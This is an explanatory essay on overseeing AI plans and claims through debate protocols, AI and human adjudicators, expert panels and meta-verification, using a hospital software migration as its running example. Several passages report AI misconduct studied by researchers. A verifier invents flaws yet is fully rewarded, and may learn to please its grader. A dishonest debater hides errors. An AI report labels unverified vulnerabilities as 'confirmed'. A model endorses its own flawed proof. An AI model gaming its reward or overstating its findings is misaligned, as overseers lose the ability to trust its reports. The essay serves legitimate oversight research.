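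Claim C, the forecast about night staff, meets none of the requirements. The planner and the critic could agree that staff will perform every check on the first night but disagree about the sixth week. The judge could ask each for a forecast for the third week and keep halving the period in dispute until it was one night in November. But nobody has a rule for predicting what the nurses will do on Wednesday from what they did on Tuesday, so the head pharmacist would still have a forecast to check, and one night's forecast is just as hard to check as the original.

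### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a looser procedure that could cover questions of this kind. Given a question or a proposed action, two AI systems take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The systems are rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case and keep arguing it until the judge can see the problem.

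Irving and his co-authors also proved that, in an idealised version of debate, a judge who can do only quick calculations can correctly decide any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching two far more powerful debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe many of them are much too hard for the judge alone.

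The judge may not have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect. If a network of $s$ simple logical operations can compute the answer, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits, less than it takes to store four letters of ordinary text.

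These results limit the judge's work but not the debaters'. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find where the other went wrong, but real critics often can't.

### Errors that nobody can locate

After running debates between people, Barnes and Christiano described what they called the *obfuscated argument problem* in *Debate update* (2020). One side presents a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the faulty step.

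For example, a calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can quickly run a refined version of this test on numbers hundreds of digits long, but finding the factors of such a number can be impractically slow.

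Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number of this kind is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,024 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If the rules require it to name the false one, it can only guess, and it will nearly always lose. Halving doesn't help, because the honest debater must know the correct result at every stage to steer the search towards the error.

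A plan can create the same problem even if no one is dishonest. Suppose the planner divides the hospital's weekend migration into 200 tasks and gives a reasonable-looking time for each. The critic claims the migration will overrun because similar ones nearly always have, but can't say which task will take too long. A judge who requires the critic to identify the wrong estimate will reject this claim, even though it is probably true.

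One remedy is to make the planner write out the whole argument in steps that the judge could check. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol of this kind, called *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater can always win without enormous computing power. But the argument becomes long. In the code-review example, the writer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when another AI system could check a short version.

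### Estimating doubt instead of naming the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which the critic does not have to find the error. The planner (the prover) splits its claim into parts, and the critic (the estimator) estimates the probability that each part is true. The planner then picks a part whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach a question small enough for the judge. The planner gains by correctly pointing out errors in the critic's estimates, and gains more for larger errors.

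Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its parts are true, and exactly one part is false, but neither side knows which. The critic gives each part a 10% chance of being the false one. Whichever part the planner picks will probably be true, so the critic's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If the planner hides the error among ten smaller parts at the next level, the estimate there will be off by about 0.01. The planner therefore earns almost nothing, and the critic wins without finding the flaw.

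Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest planner wins under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every question that arises as it splits the claim, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are related, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

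for some small number $\rho$.

The hospital's schedule shows how demanding this is. If one overrun among the 200 tasks would ruin the weekend, and exactly one task picked at random will overrun, then each estimate has only a 1-in-200 chance of being wrong but the plan is certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 200. Now suppose the schedule has enough spare time that it fails only if at least 50 tasks overrun. The spare time makes the plan safer. It also makes the plan easier to judge, because failure is certain only if the tasks have on average at least a one-in-four chance of overrunning, so $\rho$ falls to 4.

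Many plans are more like the first schedule, with a chain of steps that all have to work. If the planner has no stable argument for such a plan, it loses even when the plan is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. As a result, the hospital might postpone a migration that would have gone well.

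When the planner is dishonest, the critic is guaranteed to do well only on average over many questions. The computing power the critic needs also grows by a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, which is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so the planner has to split its claims into very few parts at a time. The theorem contained an error when the paper first appeared. Three of the authors traced it to the definition of stability and published a corrected version in July 2026.

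### Checking parts at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that removes some of these limits. The critic can object that an argument is too sensitive to single errors, and if a calculation confirms this, the planner loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the dispute continues there. The critic needs to understand how the parts support the conclusion, but it doesn't need to know which one is false.

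If the schedule has spare time, the claim that the weekend will succeed can be false only if at least 50 estimates are bad. A task picked at random then has at least a one-in-four chance of having a bad estimate, and a judge who checked 16 random tasks would miss all the bad estimates about 1% of the time. If the schedule has no spare time and only one estimate is bad, 16 checks would miss it 92% of the time. Both figures hold only if the judge can recognise a bad estimate when checking it.

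If the tasks are also too complicated to judge and have to be split again, the chances of catching a false claim at each level multiply. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of splitting, one run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so the two sides would need about 290 runs to be 99% sure of catching one. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do much better if it can use only the judge's verdicts on individual points. Their guarantee holds for every question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, and this matters to a hospital that will carry out only one migration.

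### How AI critics affect weaker AI judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, but experiments led by Julian Michael in 2023 and Akbir Khan in 2024 found a benefit when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that the benefit shrank when the judge could see everything, so some of it may have come from the quotations rather than the arguing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add in *FindTheFlaws* that most such studies focused far more on whether the judge reached the right verdict than on whether the judge found the true flaw. A judge who rejects a bad plan for the wrong reason may well lead the planner to change a part that works.

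In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported a test in which the judge could see everything. A strong model answered a problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. In the *consultancy* condition, the judge heard only the model that wrote the answer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

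They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. F1 combines precision with *recall*, the share of a category that the judge identifies. A judge can't get a high macro-F1 just by agreeing. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge who endorses all of them is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge worked through the answer: consultancy → debate |
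|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two results are not, though the true gains there could be as large as roughly 3 to 5 points. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so they put the range at 7 to 16. Where debate helped, the judges improved mostly by endorsing fewer wrong answers.

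The three gains came where both of the team's conditions held: the critic outperformed the judge, and the judge checked the criticism. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge alone, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it. The last column of the table, based on a reviewed sample of correct verdicts, shows that those judges did less of their own checking when they had a critic. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

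The gap in ability between critic and judge seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with the same large model that acted as critic, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain shrank because the stronger judge needed less help, not because judging after a debate had become less accurate.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. Giving the programming judges a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap, so the benefit didn't come just from having more text to read.

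For the hospital, this suggests asking for one independent criticism and checking it before trying several rounds of argument. But Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got different results on rebuttals in 2026. It generated many answers to each of 28 questions and kept those the judge scored highest, which is a harder test of the judge. Adding a rebuttal made the chosen answers more accurate on programming tasks and logic puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. The group also noticed that a critic that couldn't think privately would raise several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

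In June 2026 the same team, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems. *When does debate help a weak judge?* now reports gains over consultancy in five of eight pairings. On mathematics, though, some of debate's apparent gain arose because one-sided advocacy had lowered the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after the answer's author had defended it, and 0.746 after a debate. A head pharmacist who can't arrange for a critic may do better to read the plan without hearing the planner defend it.

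The update also raises doubts about how much the judges were checking. With the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the team suspects that the judges largely accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, debate made the judge about as good as the critic but did little to guard against the critic's mistakes. One reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant grader than a debate opponent, and the team accepts that its format isn't adversarial.

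Plans usually lack the answer keys that code and puzzles have. The team ran into a related problem early on with a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench. Judges endorsed officially wrong answers 30% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 90% of the time after a debate. The researchers attributed this to the benchmark and found at least one fault in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task said that a range of dates included both its first and last day, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the official test accepted only nine. Both debaters gave the sensible answer and the judge agreed, so the test marked them all wrong. An unclear requirement in a plan could cause the same trouble, and there would be no test to reveal it.

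### Evidence and explanations for human judges

People who judge with AI help can also repeat the AI's mistakes when its explanation is persuasive. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking paid raters whether sentences written by an AI system were factually accurate. They focused on 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of these, while raters working alone averaged 69.3%.

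Some other groups of raters saw only the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had quoted from websites. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict or stated confidence. The search results and quotations alone raised accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement.

Dividing the sentences by whether the fact-checker was right shows why. When it was right, raters who saw the quoted evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did not lower their scores. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored even higher when the fact-checker was right, up to 86%, but significantly lower than unaided raters when it was wrong.

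One group of raters saw a single-turn debate, made up of two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The debate didn't mislead the raters, but it didn't help them either, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored it.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. By a later round, raters working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and they did worse when shown the verdict and confidence along with everything else. A head pharmacist who has reviewed many plans may therefore need a different kind of help from one reviewing their first.

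A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, supports the same conclusion. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that included spotting unsafe plans for AI agents. Some raters saw three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Others got the task in smaller pieces, most of which the AI had already filled in.

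Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller pieces. But on questions that the AI got wrong, the raters' majority answer was right about 36% of the time without help and about 21% with either kind of help. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the smaller pieces. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused these differences. Even so, a hospital that measured only overall accuracy could adopt such a tool without noticing that its staff were missing more unsafe plans.

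They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice, but have not tested this. It would take the head pharmacist a few minutes per claim.

### Arguing about claim C

An exchange about claim C should start with a specific version of the claim. The critic might say that by the fourth week, more than a fifth of high-risk doses on night shifts will go out without a second nurse's confirmation. It supplies the relevant passages from studies of other hospitals without summarizing what they prove. The head pharmacist writes down a first estimate before reading further.

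The planner replies that the new software won't release a dose until a second person logs in, so the low rates at other hospitals don't apply. The critic answers that the second login doesn't prove anyone checked the dose, because a busy nurse can log in for a colleague without looking. The planner says that nurses will have time to look. The dispute is now about staffing rather than human nature, and the head pharmacist can ask how often two qualified nurses are free at three in the morning.

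How much we learn from checking one of the critic's claims depends on the structure of the argument. If the critic's forecast rests on one ward with an unusually bad rota, a single correction could overturn it. But if the critic claims that eight of the hospital's ten wards are short of nurses at night, the critic could be wrong about two and still have a strong case, and checking a few wards at random would be a fair test.

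Even then, the head pharmacist would have shown only that the conditions for skipping checks exist. Someone would still have to predict whether tired nurses will skip them, and the ward managers who work with those nurses are better placed to do that.

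## Handing the question to experts, panels or another AI

Suppose the head pharmacist asks two ward managers whether night staff will skip the new double-check. One expects them to start skipping it within two weeks, and the other insists that nurses take dosing errors too seriously to do that. Both know far more about night shifts than the pharmacist, who now has to decide which of them to believe.

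In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree when the layperson can't evaluate their reasons. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether further experts agree, what credentials each one has, whether either has something to gain, and how often each has been right before. He thought past record was probably the best of these.

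### Signs of reliability that an AI system can imitate

A layperson who can't follow a dispute may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warned that this might only show who debates better. With AI systems, this is even weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a fluent answer to any objection, whichever side it is on.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman made the point with probabilities. If expert X alleges a flaw, then expert Y's agreement adds something only when

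$$\Pr(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ is right}) > \Pr(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ is wrong})$$

Suppose X alleges a flaw and Y reviews the allegation. If Y agrees with 90% of X's true allegations and 30% of X's false ones, Y's agreement triples the odds that the flaw is real. If Y agrees with 90% of both, Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. Ten copies of one AI model can look like ten experts but agree with each other's false allegations almost as often as with the true ones, so their agreement adds little evidence.

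A person's degree takes years to earn. An AI model's nearest equivalent is its test scores, which may be genuine but are weak evidence of what it knows about pharmacy databases if the tests were in mathematics. The model's interests are even harder to see. The pharmacist may know that one of the ward managers has a stake in the answer, because that manager would have to find the extra nurse, but probably doesn't know what kinds of answer a company rewarded when it trained its model.

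A track record is the hardest sign of expertise to fake. Goldman pointed out that a layperson can't evaluate an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. A model can invent a history of successes, but it can't alter a record the hospital has kept itself. But a new model has no such record, and an update may make an old model's record misleading.

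### A panel of models, with people for the disputed cases

Human experts are scarce, so Marro and colleagues tested a way to use them sparingly. Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, ranks AI models by grading difficult mathematical answers. It counts an answer as correct unless a critic raises a specific objection that is upheld.

Eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. The other seven models could attempt each question, so there were 2,464 possible answers. To prevent models from winning with impossible questions, each model also had to answer its own questions, and all the others could challenge those answers. This filter left 1,897 possible answers, of which the models produced 1,819.

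The model that wrote each question then acted as critic. The critics accepted 1,201 answers and alleged flaws in about 620. Critic and answerer could argue for up to five turns each, and either could concede. After the exchange, the models that had no part in it voted. A unanimous verdict stood; otherwise the claim went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip claims outside their competence. A second person reviewed verdicts given with low confidence, and a third settled disagreements.

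The voters had to agree unanimously on the reason as well as the result. They had separate options for rejecting a critic who was simply wrong, one who had found only a trivial flaw, and one who had named the wrong flaw in an answer that contained a different one. A hospital would want to keep the last kind separate, since it covers the case where claim B is false but the conversion program drops decimal points.

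The panel unanimously upheld 566 claims and unanimously rejected 10, leaving 44 for people to decide. Judging from the published totals, people upheld roughly 27 of those. The panel therefore sided with the critic in about 98% of its unanimous decisions, while people sided with the critic in less than two-thirds of the cases where the panel split. Disagreement among models seems a reasonable sign that a claim needs human review.

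People adjudicated 186 claims, most of them from preliminary work, and the labelling took about 90 person-hours. If those hours cover all 186 claims, each took about half a person-hour. The hospital could spend that long on each of three claims, but not on each of several hundred.

### Answers too obscure to check

A critic in this scheme can also object that an answer is impossible to check. To make this *obscurity* claim, the critic has to identify a particular gap, such as a major step with no justification or a computation too long to verify in the time allowed. If the adjudicators uphold the claim, the answer loses, even if it is correct.

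The obscurity rule penalizes the planner for an unclear plan, which is sensible because the planner can clarify it most easily. Suppose the rollback script calls another program that the planner left out of the plan. Nobody can then tell whether claim A is true. The rule requires the planner to supply the missing program or lose the point. Without the rule, the claim stays unresolved, and the head pharmacist has to choose on Friday between delay and risk.

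But if the judge upholds a claim that part of the plan is obscure, that shows only that the part needs rewriting, and the hospital shouldn't count it as a flaw. A critic could also abuse the rule by calling any complicated plan obscure if the budget for checking is small enough, so the judge should fix the budget before hearing the objections.

### What agreement on rankings proves

Marro and colleagues next replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, and the rankings barely changed. GPT-3.5's adjudications ranked the models' question-answering ability exactly as the human adjudications had. Five of the other models produced rankings that differed from the human one only by swapping a single pair of neighbours (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.93). Marro and colleagues conclude that weak models can adjudicate very reliably.

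The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because a ranking of models can be correct even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. If one model's answers are right 90% of the time and another's 50%, and an adjudicator gets one verdict in five wrong at random, the models will appear to be right 74% and 50% of the time, so their order is unchanged. Some of the eight models were further apart than that. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GPT-3.5 scored about 6% and GPT-5.2 about 95%.

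The human verdicts also had little influence on the rankings, since people decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, about 2%. It is easy to agree on individual verdicts when nearly all the claims are valid. An adjudicator that upheld every claim without reading it would have matched 98% of the panel's unanimous verdicts.

Marro and colleagues show one case in which GPT-3.5, acting as judge, contradicted itself. An answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator, and the model that wrote it conceded the mistake. GPT-3.5 ruled that the critic was wrong, but wrote in its explanation that the concession showed the criticism to be valid. One such error has little effect on a ranking built from almost two thousand outcomes, but a hospital that asks about one rollback script gets a single verdict, which could be wrong in the same way.

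Some wrong answers also survived every critic. Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to compare 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. It classified 160 pairs (4.2%) as contradictory, so at least one answer in each must be wrong. For pairs from the four strongest models, the share was at most 0.4%. This low share is encouraging, but two models that make the same mistake will also agree.

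### Training a model to check alleged flaws

Developers can train a model specifically to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, rather than use a general-purpose one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs. The method, called *meta-verification*, is a second check on whether the flaws that a first checker named really exist. DeepSeek needed it because of a weakness in how it had trained the first checker.

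That first checker, the *verifier*, reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a grade: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs on the same scale. If $s$ is their grade and $s'$ the verifier's, the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This formula does not depend on the list of flaws. Suppose a proof deserves a grade of 0 because step 9 divides by zero. A verifier that overlooks step 9, invents an error in step 3 and grades the proof 0 earns the full reward. Training on grades alone can therefore produce a verifier that recognises bad proofs but makes up the reasons.

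To fix this, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to score the verifier's written analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the grade. They trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those scores. Then they trained the verifier further with a new reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

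$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the verifier sets out its analysis and grade in the required form and 0 if it doesn't, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. For the proof that divides by zero, the rewards might look like this:

| Verifier's analysis | $R_{\text{format}}$ | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names step 9, grades 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
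| Names step 9, grades 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Invents an error in step 3, grades 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because Shao and colleagues multiply the three terms, a correct grade can't make up for an invented flaw. If they had averaged the terms, the verifier that invented the flaw would still have earned two-thirds of the maximum.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for getting high scores from the meta-verifier. The verifier may now invent fewer flaws, or it may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. Only fresh scores from mathematicians could distinguish between these explanations.

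Shao and colleagues then labelled new proofs with the two models alone. The verifier analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and the analysis counts only if most assessments confirm it. A proof is labelled with the lowest grade it received if enough confirmed analyses gave it that grade. If no analysis yields a genuine flaw, the label is 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement when they checked.

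More convincing evidence comes from competition problems, where mathematicians graded the results. With extensive self-checking, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. This is good evidence that the procedure as a whole can distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones, but it doesn't show how often an individual alleged flaw is real.

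The team also noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to declare it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The hospital has the same reason not to let the planner judge alleged flaws in its own plan.

### How often experts agree about a criticism

Meta-verification starts from expert labels, so it works best where experts agree. Mathematicians, for example, can usually settle whether a step in a proof contains an error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied subjects where such questions are harder to settle. They asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it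 was significant and whether it was supported by enough evidence.

Two scientists independently assessed 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct in 85.8% of cases. When both judged a criticism correct, they gave it the same rating on a three-level scale of significance only 59.9% of the time.

The 85.8% agreement overstates how consistently the scientists rejected the same criticisms, because they accepted most of what they read. Both accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on 129. So when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other rejected it only about 36% of the time. Part of this disagreement may reflect different standards of clarity, since a criticism had to be clearly stated to count as correct. Even so, if one expert tells a head pharmacist that an alleged flaw isn't real, the next could quite easily say the opposite.

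Kim and colleagues then gave the 908 criticisms to three AI models, which could read the papers and any code submitted with them. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, GPT-5.4 82.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.5%. By this measure, the models did about as well as the second scientist.

A closer look at GPT-5.4 is less flattering. These are its verdicts on the criticisms where the two scientists agreed:

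| | Both scientists accepted | Both scientists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 accepted | 702 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 rejected | 41 | 23 |

The adjudicator wrongly rejected 6% of the valid criticisms and wrongly accepted 36% of the invalid ones. The rate of wrong acceptances is the one that matters when most allegations are wrong, but it was measured on only 36 cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Given 1,000 claims of which 50 are real, an adjudicator with these error rates would uphold about 47 real claims and 343 false ones, so only 12% of the claims it upheld would be real.

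In most of the wrongful rejections, GPT-5.4 found something in the paper that partly answered a criticism and treated it as a complete answer. One reviewer had asked for sample sizes to appear consistently, either in the text or in the figure legends. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually gave them in the text, missing the request for consistency. In the hospital, an adjudicator might similarly reject claim A because the plan includes an export of recent orders, without noticing that the export covers only one ward.

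The invalid criticisms that GPT-5.4 accepted often used impressive technical language. In one, an AI reviewer called a paper's method "mathematically impossible", citing a well-known problem with data that record only proportions. The problem is real, but the method dealt with it, and GPT-5.4 hadn't checked. AI models wrote 10 of the 13 invalid criticisms it accepted. Kim and colleagues also believe GPT-5.4 was too strict with people's informal wording, since people wrote 29 of the 41 valid criticisms it rejected. That is weaker evidence, because people wrote 63% of all the criticisms.

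GPT-5.4 also carried conclusions over from one criticism to the next. The file of human reviews for a paper on a light-emitting device seems to have included comments on a different paper. Once GPT-5.4 had classified a reviewer as discussing the wrong paper, it rejected that reviewer's relevant comments too. An adjudicator that starts afresh with each claim would avoid this, but it would have to reread the plan each time.

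### Who knows what the plan is for

An adjudicator can understand all the technical details and still not know what the plan is supposed to achieve. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving outsiders too little information to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who assessed this agreed that the information was missing, but called the criticism irrelevant because CERN researchers keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. Scientists noted ignorance of a field's norms more often than any other weakness in the AI reviews, in 54 of 260 comments.

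*ProofCouncil* reports a similar problem in mathematics. Researchers reviewed the system's attempts at 21 of their own open problems and found that two attempts had correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended. The AI critic was unlikely to catch this because it read the problem the same way as the AI author, so catching it took someone who knew the intended meaning.

People who set a plan's purpose, or who will have to live with its results, have *standing*, which is different from expertise. They can say whether a defect matters in a way that a more skilled outsider can't.

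Expert review made a large difference when the maintainers of curl received a report from Anthropic's model Mythos in May 2026. Somebody with access to the model had scanned curl's code on the maintainers' behalf, and the report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg remarks in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the AI had done the confirming itself. After spending some hours on the five, the curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives that described shortcomings curl's documentation already explains to programmers.

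An outside security firm that reproduced those three behaviours might well have seen what the report described. To reject the claims, it would also have needed to know what curl promises its users. Those promises were written down, so a more careful AI adjudicator could have looked them up, but the wards' habits with a paper log probably aren't written down anywhere.

In November 2026, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent a larger batch of 45 reports of vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real defect, but only five of those defects met the project's standard for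 a vulnerability.

But the maintainers had recently raised that standard, and some of the 36 might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg also admits he can't help taking criticism of curl personally. People with standing usually have an interest in the verdict, which is one of Goldman's reasons for caution. The curl project reduces this risk of bias by making many reports public and inviting outsiders to comment on those it is still assessing.

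The hospital can divide claim A among people in the same way. A database specialist decides whether the script drops orders entered after midnight. The head pharmacist decides whether that matters if staff can re-enter the orders from the paper log. The nurses who would keep the log can say whether it is likely to be complete at four in the morning.

### When critic and adjudicator make the same mistake

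An adjudicator adds little if it is wrong about the same cases as the critic. ProofCouncil uses the same model, GPT-5.5-Pro, as both author and critic, so its developers had to address this problem. The critic normally remembers earlier drafts, so they clear its memory every three rounds and require a fresh copy of the critic to approve the final proof. On one problem, the critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted the proof in seven rounds, while fresh copies rejected it every time. The human referees later found that solution incomplete.

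Clearing the memory can't remove errors that every copy tends to make. The developers later showed GPT-5.5-Pro the solution with the unproved assertion, which the critic had accepted. It partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it asked for major revisions. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the assertion was unproved, but this added little evidence because the reports had already given it that conclusion.

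Repeated verdicts from one model can also mislead people into rejecting a correct solution. Anyone who counted each of the critic's rejections as a separate opinion would have become very confident that the correct solution was wrong.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues used three AI adjudicators, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Any two of them gave the same significance rating to 85–89% of the criticisms, but each matched an individual scientist on only 54–65%. The models appear to share a standard that differs from the scientists', and Kim and colleagues say they can't tell which standard is closer to the truth. Either way, the three models' votes carry much less information than three independent votes would.

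Shared errors are especially damaging to panels. Suppose five adjudicators are each wrong on 20% of claims. The majority will be wrong on about 6% of claims if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they are all wrong on the same claims. In the second case every vote is unanimous, so a rule that sends only split votes to a human, like the one Marro and colleagues used, would miss all of the errors.

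An AI adjudicator can't reliably recognise the doubtful cases by itself, either. Kim and colleagues asked three models to predict how the two scientists would jointly judge each criticism, including whether they would disagree. With ten possible outcomes, the best model was right 44% of the time and the other two about 30%. A hospital that uses a panel should therefore also send a random sample of unanimous verdicts to a person.

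The hospital will probably get more independent judgments by giving reviewers different evidence than by adding models. One adjudicator could read the rollback script without seeing the critic's explanation, while a technician runs it on a copy of the database. Their mistakes are likely to have different causes, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two models that have read the same argument.

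### Testing the adjudicator

The hospital can measure an adjudicator's reliability before depending on it. An easy method is the *blind duplicate*, in which the adjudicator receives the same claim twice without being told. An AI system gets the claim in a new conversation each time. With people, two experts assess the claim without conferring, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

If each criticism is either true or false, then whenever two verdicts on it disagree, one of them is wrong. The scientists disagreed on 129 of 908 criticisms, so at least 129 of their 1,816 verdicts, or 7%, were wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because two verdicts that agree can both be wrong.

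Rewording the duplicate can expose particular weaknesses in the adjudicator. The pharmacist could have claim A written once as a nurse might put it and once as a database engineer might. If the adjudicator upholds only the engineer's version, it is responding to the vocabulary.

To find shared mistakes, the hospital needs cases with known answers. It could take the plan for an earlier migration that went well and make a second version with a deliberate flaw, such as deleting the step that exports recent orders. The claim that a rollback would lose recent orders is then true only of the altered version, so a good adjudicator should uphold it for that version and reject it for the original.

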